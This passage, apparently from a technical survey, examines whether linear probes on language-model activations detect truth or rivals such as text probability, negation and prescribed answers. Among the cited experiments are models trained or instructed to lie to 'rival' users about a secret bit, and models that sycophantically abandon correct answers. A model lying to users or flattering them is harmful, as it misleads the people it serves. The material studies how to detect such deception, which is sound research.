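Early layers are a weaker control than the embeddings because attention has already begun to combine words. In principle, a single layer can be enough to encode truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a toy model with only one transformer layer, and its activations came to separate true statements from false ones along a linear subspace. In the training data, true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones, so telling them apart helped the model predict what came next.

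The toy model first memorised individual facts within a few training steps and took much longer to learn to separate true from false. If larger models develop in the same way, a checkpoint saved between the two stages would be a useful control, because it would encode which city goes with which country but have no general representation of truth. A probe that scored highly on that checkpoint would probably be detecting association. An untrained network can't provide this comparison because it lacks both the facts and the truth feature.

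A rise in accuracy with depth isn't specific to truth either, and two studies of other properties found curves that resemble the ones for truth. Bollepally and colleagues used probes to tell which of ten emotions a short text described. In a small Llama model, accuracy rose from the embedding layer to a peak of 63.6% at layer 11, then fell towards the last layers. A TF-IDF classifier reached 54.6%. Ben-Ami and colleagues found that the first layer of their video models was enough to read whether the evidence had arrived, and that the signal strengthened with depth.

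Number comparisons are harder to distinguish from truth. If Qwen2.5-7B handles *larger_than* sentences as it handled the requests for a maximum, a probe that detects "the first number is larger" could improve sharply at layers 14 and 15 without detecting truth.

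## Probable text, negation and expected answers as rivals to truth

A language model can compute how probable each word is, which names belong together and what answer its instructions call for, as well as whether a sentence is true. In many datasets, each of these other features correlates with truth strongly enough that a probe could score highly by reading it instead. A classifier that counts words can miss these features because they depend on knowledge that only the language model has. Testing for them requires either training a probe on the feature itself or using statements for which the feature and truth differ.

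### Probable and improbable text

Marks and Tegmark correlated the truth of each statement with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation $r$ indicates how well probability alone could label the statements. Suppose that half of them are true and that the log probabilities of true and false statements are normally distributed with equal variance. Each class mean then lies $|r|/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ standard deviations from the midpoint, and the rule "probable means true" has an accuracy of

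$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log probability | Accuracy of "probable means true" |
|---|---|---|
| sp_en_trans | 0.95 | 99.9% |
| cities | 0.85 | 95% |
| neg_cities | −0.63 | 21% |
| neg_sp_en_trans | −0.89 | 3% |

The accuracies are rough, since real log probabilities won't be exactly normally distributed, but they still show how strong a rival text probability is on the Spanish translations, where Garg's n-gram classifier reached only 0.65. The correlation reverses under negation because "not" barely changes which word is most probable next. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country.

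Marks and Tegmark built the *likely* dataset to train probes directly on text probability. Its passages end in either LLaMA-13B's most probable token or its hundredth most probable, and the probes learned to tell the two kinds apart. One passage is a question about Python that breaks off after the word "together". Marks and Tegmark then scored the probes on the truth datasets, counting "likely" as "true".

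These probes did well on *sp_en_trans* but worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where probability and truth are negatively correlated. Marks and Tegmark conclude that language models linearly represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of text.

Mass-mean probes trained on *cities* and *neg_cities* scored 0.96 and 0.99 on *neg_sp_en_trans*, where treating probable statements as true would get about 3% right, so they can't have been relying mainly on text probability. A high score on *sp_en_trans* couldn't have shown this, because a probe that read probability would also score well there. The failure of the *likely* probes is less direct evidence, because a truth probe might read a different kind of plausibility from the one they learned. The *likely* passages often stop in mid-sentence, and an improbable last token may be odd grammatically rather than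 factually.

### Steering with the probability direction

Although the direction from *likely* classifies truth poorly overall, it has a large effect on the model's verdicts on Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark's results for mass-mean directions, where 1 again means a complete change of verdict, were:

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
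|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cities* | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| *cities* and *neg_cities* | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| *likely* | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the *likely* direction is nearly as effective as the *cities* direction at making false statements seem true, but much less effective at making true statements seem false. In the 70B model, it is better than the *cities* direction at making false statements seem true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements. Steering the negated statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would test that explanation better.

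The length of the vectors may matter too. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. For a mass-mean probe, this vector is the whole difference $\delta$ between the class means. For logistic regression, it is only the part of $\delta$ that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{LR}} = \frac{w^\top\delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad \lVert\theta_{\mathrm{LR}}\rVert \le \lVert\delta\rVert$$

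The logistic regression vector is therefore never longer than the mass-mean vector from the same data, and it can be much shorter. This difference in length may partly explain why the logistic regression direction from *likely* had effects of only 0.05 and 0.08 in the 13B model. Lengths can also differ between datasets, so a fair comparison of *likely* with *cities* would use vectors of equal length, with random vectors of that length as a control.

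### Why early truth probes failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks, for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained the probes on affirmative statements (those without "not") about several topics, then tested them first on scientific facts left out of training and then on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

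In a second experiment, they added the scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. The accuracies were:

| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |

A probe that ignored "not" would get about 18% of the negated facts right, since its correct answers would become wrong ones and vice versa. These probes scored about 40%, which is between that figure and chance. Results for companies were similar, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data.

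Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, give a geometric explanation. They approximate the activation of a statement about topic $i$ as

$$a = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average activation, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is the polarity-dependent one, along which true and false switch sides under negation.

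A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements learns $t_G + t_P$, but negated statements separate along $t_G - t_P$. This is the same algebra as for "larger" and "smaller". If a fraction $q$ of the training statements are negated, and each kind is half true, the probe's direction is proportional to

$$t_G + (1-2q)\,t_P$$

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $t_P$ cancels out. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, which makes $q$ about 3% and leaves $t_P$ at 93% of its original weight. The formula is only a rough guide here because their probes weren't mass-mean probes, but the imbalance may be one reason the extra training helped so little. They also probed much later layers than most other studies of truth.

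### Training on statements and their opposites

Bürger and colleagues trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements about five topics and tested on a sixth, using the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. The AUROC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while the AUROC along $t_P$ was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. *Social Priors* (2026) used the same method on Qwen3-32B and found an AUROC of 1.0 along $t_G$ within each kind of statement.

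Marks and Tegmark also found that training a probe on statements together with their opposites improves transfer. Adding *neg_cities* to *cities* helped mainly on the negated Spanish statements, so much of the gain came from learning to handle "not". Adding *smaller_than* to *larger_than* also raised average accuracy across the other datasets, most of which have nothing to do with numbers, which is better evidence that removing a rival feature makes a probe more general. This method isn't fully reliable, since the mass-mean probe trained on *cities* and *neg_cities* transferred poorly overall for the 70B model, and Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why.

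Even a probe that handles negation may score well on held-out statements about one topic by relying on features specific to that topic. Bürger and colleagues removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. True and false statements about cities were still linearly separable, but a direction learned from affirmative and negated city statements no longer worked on other topics.

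Probes that perform about equally well on simple statements can also differ in new situations. Bürger and colleagues compared logistic regression with their own classifier, which uses $t_G$ and a direction for whether a statement is negated. On simple statements about unfamiliar topics, logistic regression was 94.6% accurate and their classifier was 93.9% accurate. On 104 responses from role-plays, such as one in which an estate agent hides a termite problem, the accuracy of logistic regression fell to 79%, while their classifier stayed at 93.8%.

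### Whether the model or the probe is at fault

Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis, arguing that a probe's failure on negated statements mostly reflects an inconsistency in the language model. They found that in more capable Llama models, probes trained on affirmative statements generalized to negated ones on more topics. In Llama-2-13B-Chat and more capable models, the choice of probe made little difference.

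The trend is clear, but the test for success was lenient, because any AUROC above 0.5 counted, even 0.55. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that the reversal under negation can disappear a few layers later.

A failure to transfer doesn't show that a model lacks a consistent truth direction either, because a probe with better training data could still find one. As with number comparisons, a mass-mean probe transfers correctly only if the shared feature is the stronger one, which here means that $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues found a general truth direction in the chat version of Llama-2-13B, even though Bao and colleagues' probes failed on two of six topics in that model. The more capable models may just make $t_G$ easier to find from affirmative statements alone.

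### When the prescribed answer is also the true one

A probe can also track the answer a model is supposed to give instead of the true answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, from September 2026, shows this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial so the letter itself isn't a cue.

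| Label | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we train a probe only on ally trials. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every trial, so training on either label is the same calculation and gives the same probe. The paper calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing". On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite, and reversing a label turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$. Therefore

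$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

If an ally-trained probe scores very low for truth on rival trials, it must score very high for the prescribed answer. Its low truth score doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

The paper compared these probes with probes trained on a mixture of ally and rival trials, always using the true bit as the label. These are some of the AUROCs on held-out rival trials at the final layer:

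| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives rivals a constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, gives rivals a constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

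The last two models also learned by reward, but they gave every rival the same value regardless of the secret bit. Their ally-trained probes mostly followed the truth, although the two labels were also identical in training. The training labels don't determine which feature a probe will follow on new data.

Testing on more ally trials wouldn't help. For one system prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, the paper compared a probe trained under that prompt with one trained under a different prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

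The perfect scores after mixed training show that the true bit is linearly recoverable, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The mixed probes had about 700 training examples, including labelled rival trials, instead of 350, and the paper didn't compare training sets of equal size. Someone monitoring a model that hasn't been caught lying may also have no labelled lies to train on.

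Second, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be finding a stored copy of it. Another version of the game tests this by making the model infer the bit. For example, one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and the prompt defines the bit as 1 if the first queue holds fewer. In Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas the bit was readable by layer 4 when the prompt stated it. This delay is evidence against simple copying. However, no model reliably deceived rivals in this version, and the ally-trained probe's AUROC fell only to 0.374 in a repeat run with Gemma, so the near-zero score has been shown only in the simpler game.

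### Data on which truth and its rival disagree

To rule out probability, negation or prescribed answers as what a probe detects, researchers need data on which that rival and truth disagree. If the two agree on every statement, a perfect truth probe and a perfect probe for the rival give identical scores, however many statements there are.

| Rival | Agrees with truth on | Disagrees with truth on |
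|---|---|---|
| Text probability | Most Spanish translations | Most negated translations |
| Association between city and country | *cities* | *neg_cities* |
| The first number is larger | *larger_than* | *smaller_than* |
| Prescribed answer | Ally trials | Rival trials |
| Common belief | Simple, uncontroversial facts | Widespread misconceptions |

Including a few statements on which truth and the rival disagree isn't enough if researchers report only average accuracy over a large test set. If the two disagree on 3% of statements, a probe that tracks the rival perfectly still scores 97%. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy on those statements separately.

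Statements on which truth and a rival disagree can reveal that a probe relies on the rival if they are in the test set, and can prevent this if enough of them are in the training set. Someone has to think of the rival before either can work. For example, success on *neg_cities* is evidence against simple association, but it doesn't test whether the probe tracks common belief, since most people who know that Baghdad is in Iraq would also agree that it isn't in China.

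### Transfer across kinds of truth

Testing a probe on very different kinds of truth might exclude many rivals at once, including ones that nobody has named. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried this with five kinds:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
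| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information. |

The first four sets have about 1,200 statements each. The language model Gemini-3-Pro wrote them, and the researchers filtered them by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 examples from an existing dataset. Ying and colleagues trained logistic regressions on layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using activations averaged over the tokens of the model's reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth, and the probes transferred well among the five kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts.

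This is good evidence against rival explanations specific to one subject, such as an association between cities and countries, but weaker evidence against those that all five sets share. Frodo's journey isn't a fact about the world, so a probe that transfers from physics to fiction might be detecting whether a statement matches what people usually write.

The four generated sets could also share a cue in their wording. Gemini-3-Pro made the false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not" or "no", as in "Peter Pan cannot fly". A probe that treats negation as a sign of falsehood would gain some accuracy on all four sets. Training a classifier on only the text of one set and testing it on another would show how much accuracy such cues can provide.

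Expected answers are another possible rival, because the prompt for the four generated sets was "Please tell me a fact." A true reply is also the expected one. Ying and colleagues built two further datasets to separate honesty from agreement with the user:

- **Sycophantic lying.** They first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions. They then repeated each question with a message in which a supposed expert favoured a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model abandons its original answer to agree with the expert. In the matching honest case, the expert favours the model's original answer.
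- **Inverted expectations.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A false statement is then what the user expects, and a true statement counts as a lie.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth mostly failed on both, with AUROCs around 0.55. On the inverted data, a probe for literal truth should score close to 0, because true statements are labeled as lies, and a probe for the expected answer should score close to 1. A score near 0.55 fits neither explanation on its own. The probes may combine both features, or the instruction to be dishonest may change how the model represents truth.

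The failure on sycophantic lies is harder to explain if the probes detect what the model represents as true. These answers are letters rather than statements, which may contribute to the failure. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because transfer was better in the base models, before they were trained as chat assistants. Probes trained on every kind of truth except ethical reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter base Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

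### What joint training recovers

A single probe trained on all the datasets together performed nearly as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on narrower datasets miss it. In their view, a model has truth directions ranging from fully general to domain-specific, the "spectrum" of the paper's title.

Joint training could also succeed without a shared direction. Suppose each domain $k$ separates true from false along its own direction $d_k$, and that these directions are at right angles. A joint probe can add them up:

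$$w = \sum_k s_k d_k, \qquad s_k = \pm 1$$

The probe classifies every domain correctly when every $s_k$ is +1. If we reverse the labels in one domain, changing the sign of its $s_k$ restores perfect accuracy. The strong transfer among the five kinds of truth shows that they share something, but sycophantic lies, where transfer was poor, may not share it. One could test this by reversing only the sycophancy labels and retraining the joint probe. If it did just as well, its original success would not be evidence that sycophantic lies share a direction with other falsehoods.

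The inverted data already contain such a reversal, since true statements there have the label that false statements have elsewhere. A joint probe that classifies both kinds of data correctly can't be reading literal truth alone. Something closer to "the reply is what the prompt calls for" would fit the labels better, so the prescribed answer is again a rival to truth.

Ying and colleagues also looked for narrow directions by removing the shared ones from the activations and training new probes on the remainder. Many of these probes were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the others. Like Bürger and colleagues' results for cities, this shows that high accuracy within one domain doesn't require a general truth feature.

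To predict which probes would transfer, they compared the directions of a probe trained on one dataset ($w_A$) and a probe trained on the test dataset ($w_B$):

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe $B$ classifies that data almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of $B$ must also do well. The measure is useful for comparing probes, but two probes can agree because they both read the same rival to truth.

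Steering did not add support for the general direction. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, the domain-specific directions widened the gap in log probability between right and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, and the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are small. They suggest that the general direction did worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy narrowed the gap even more.
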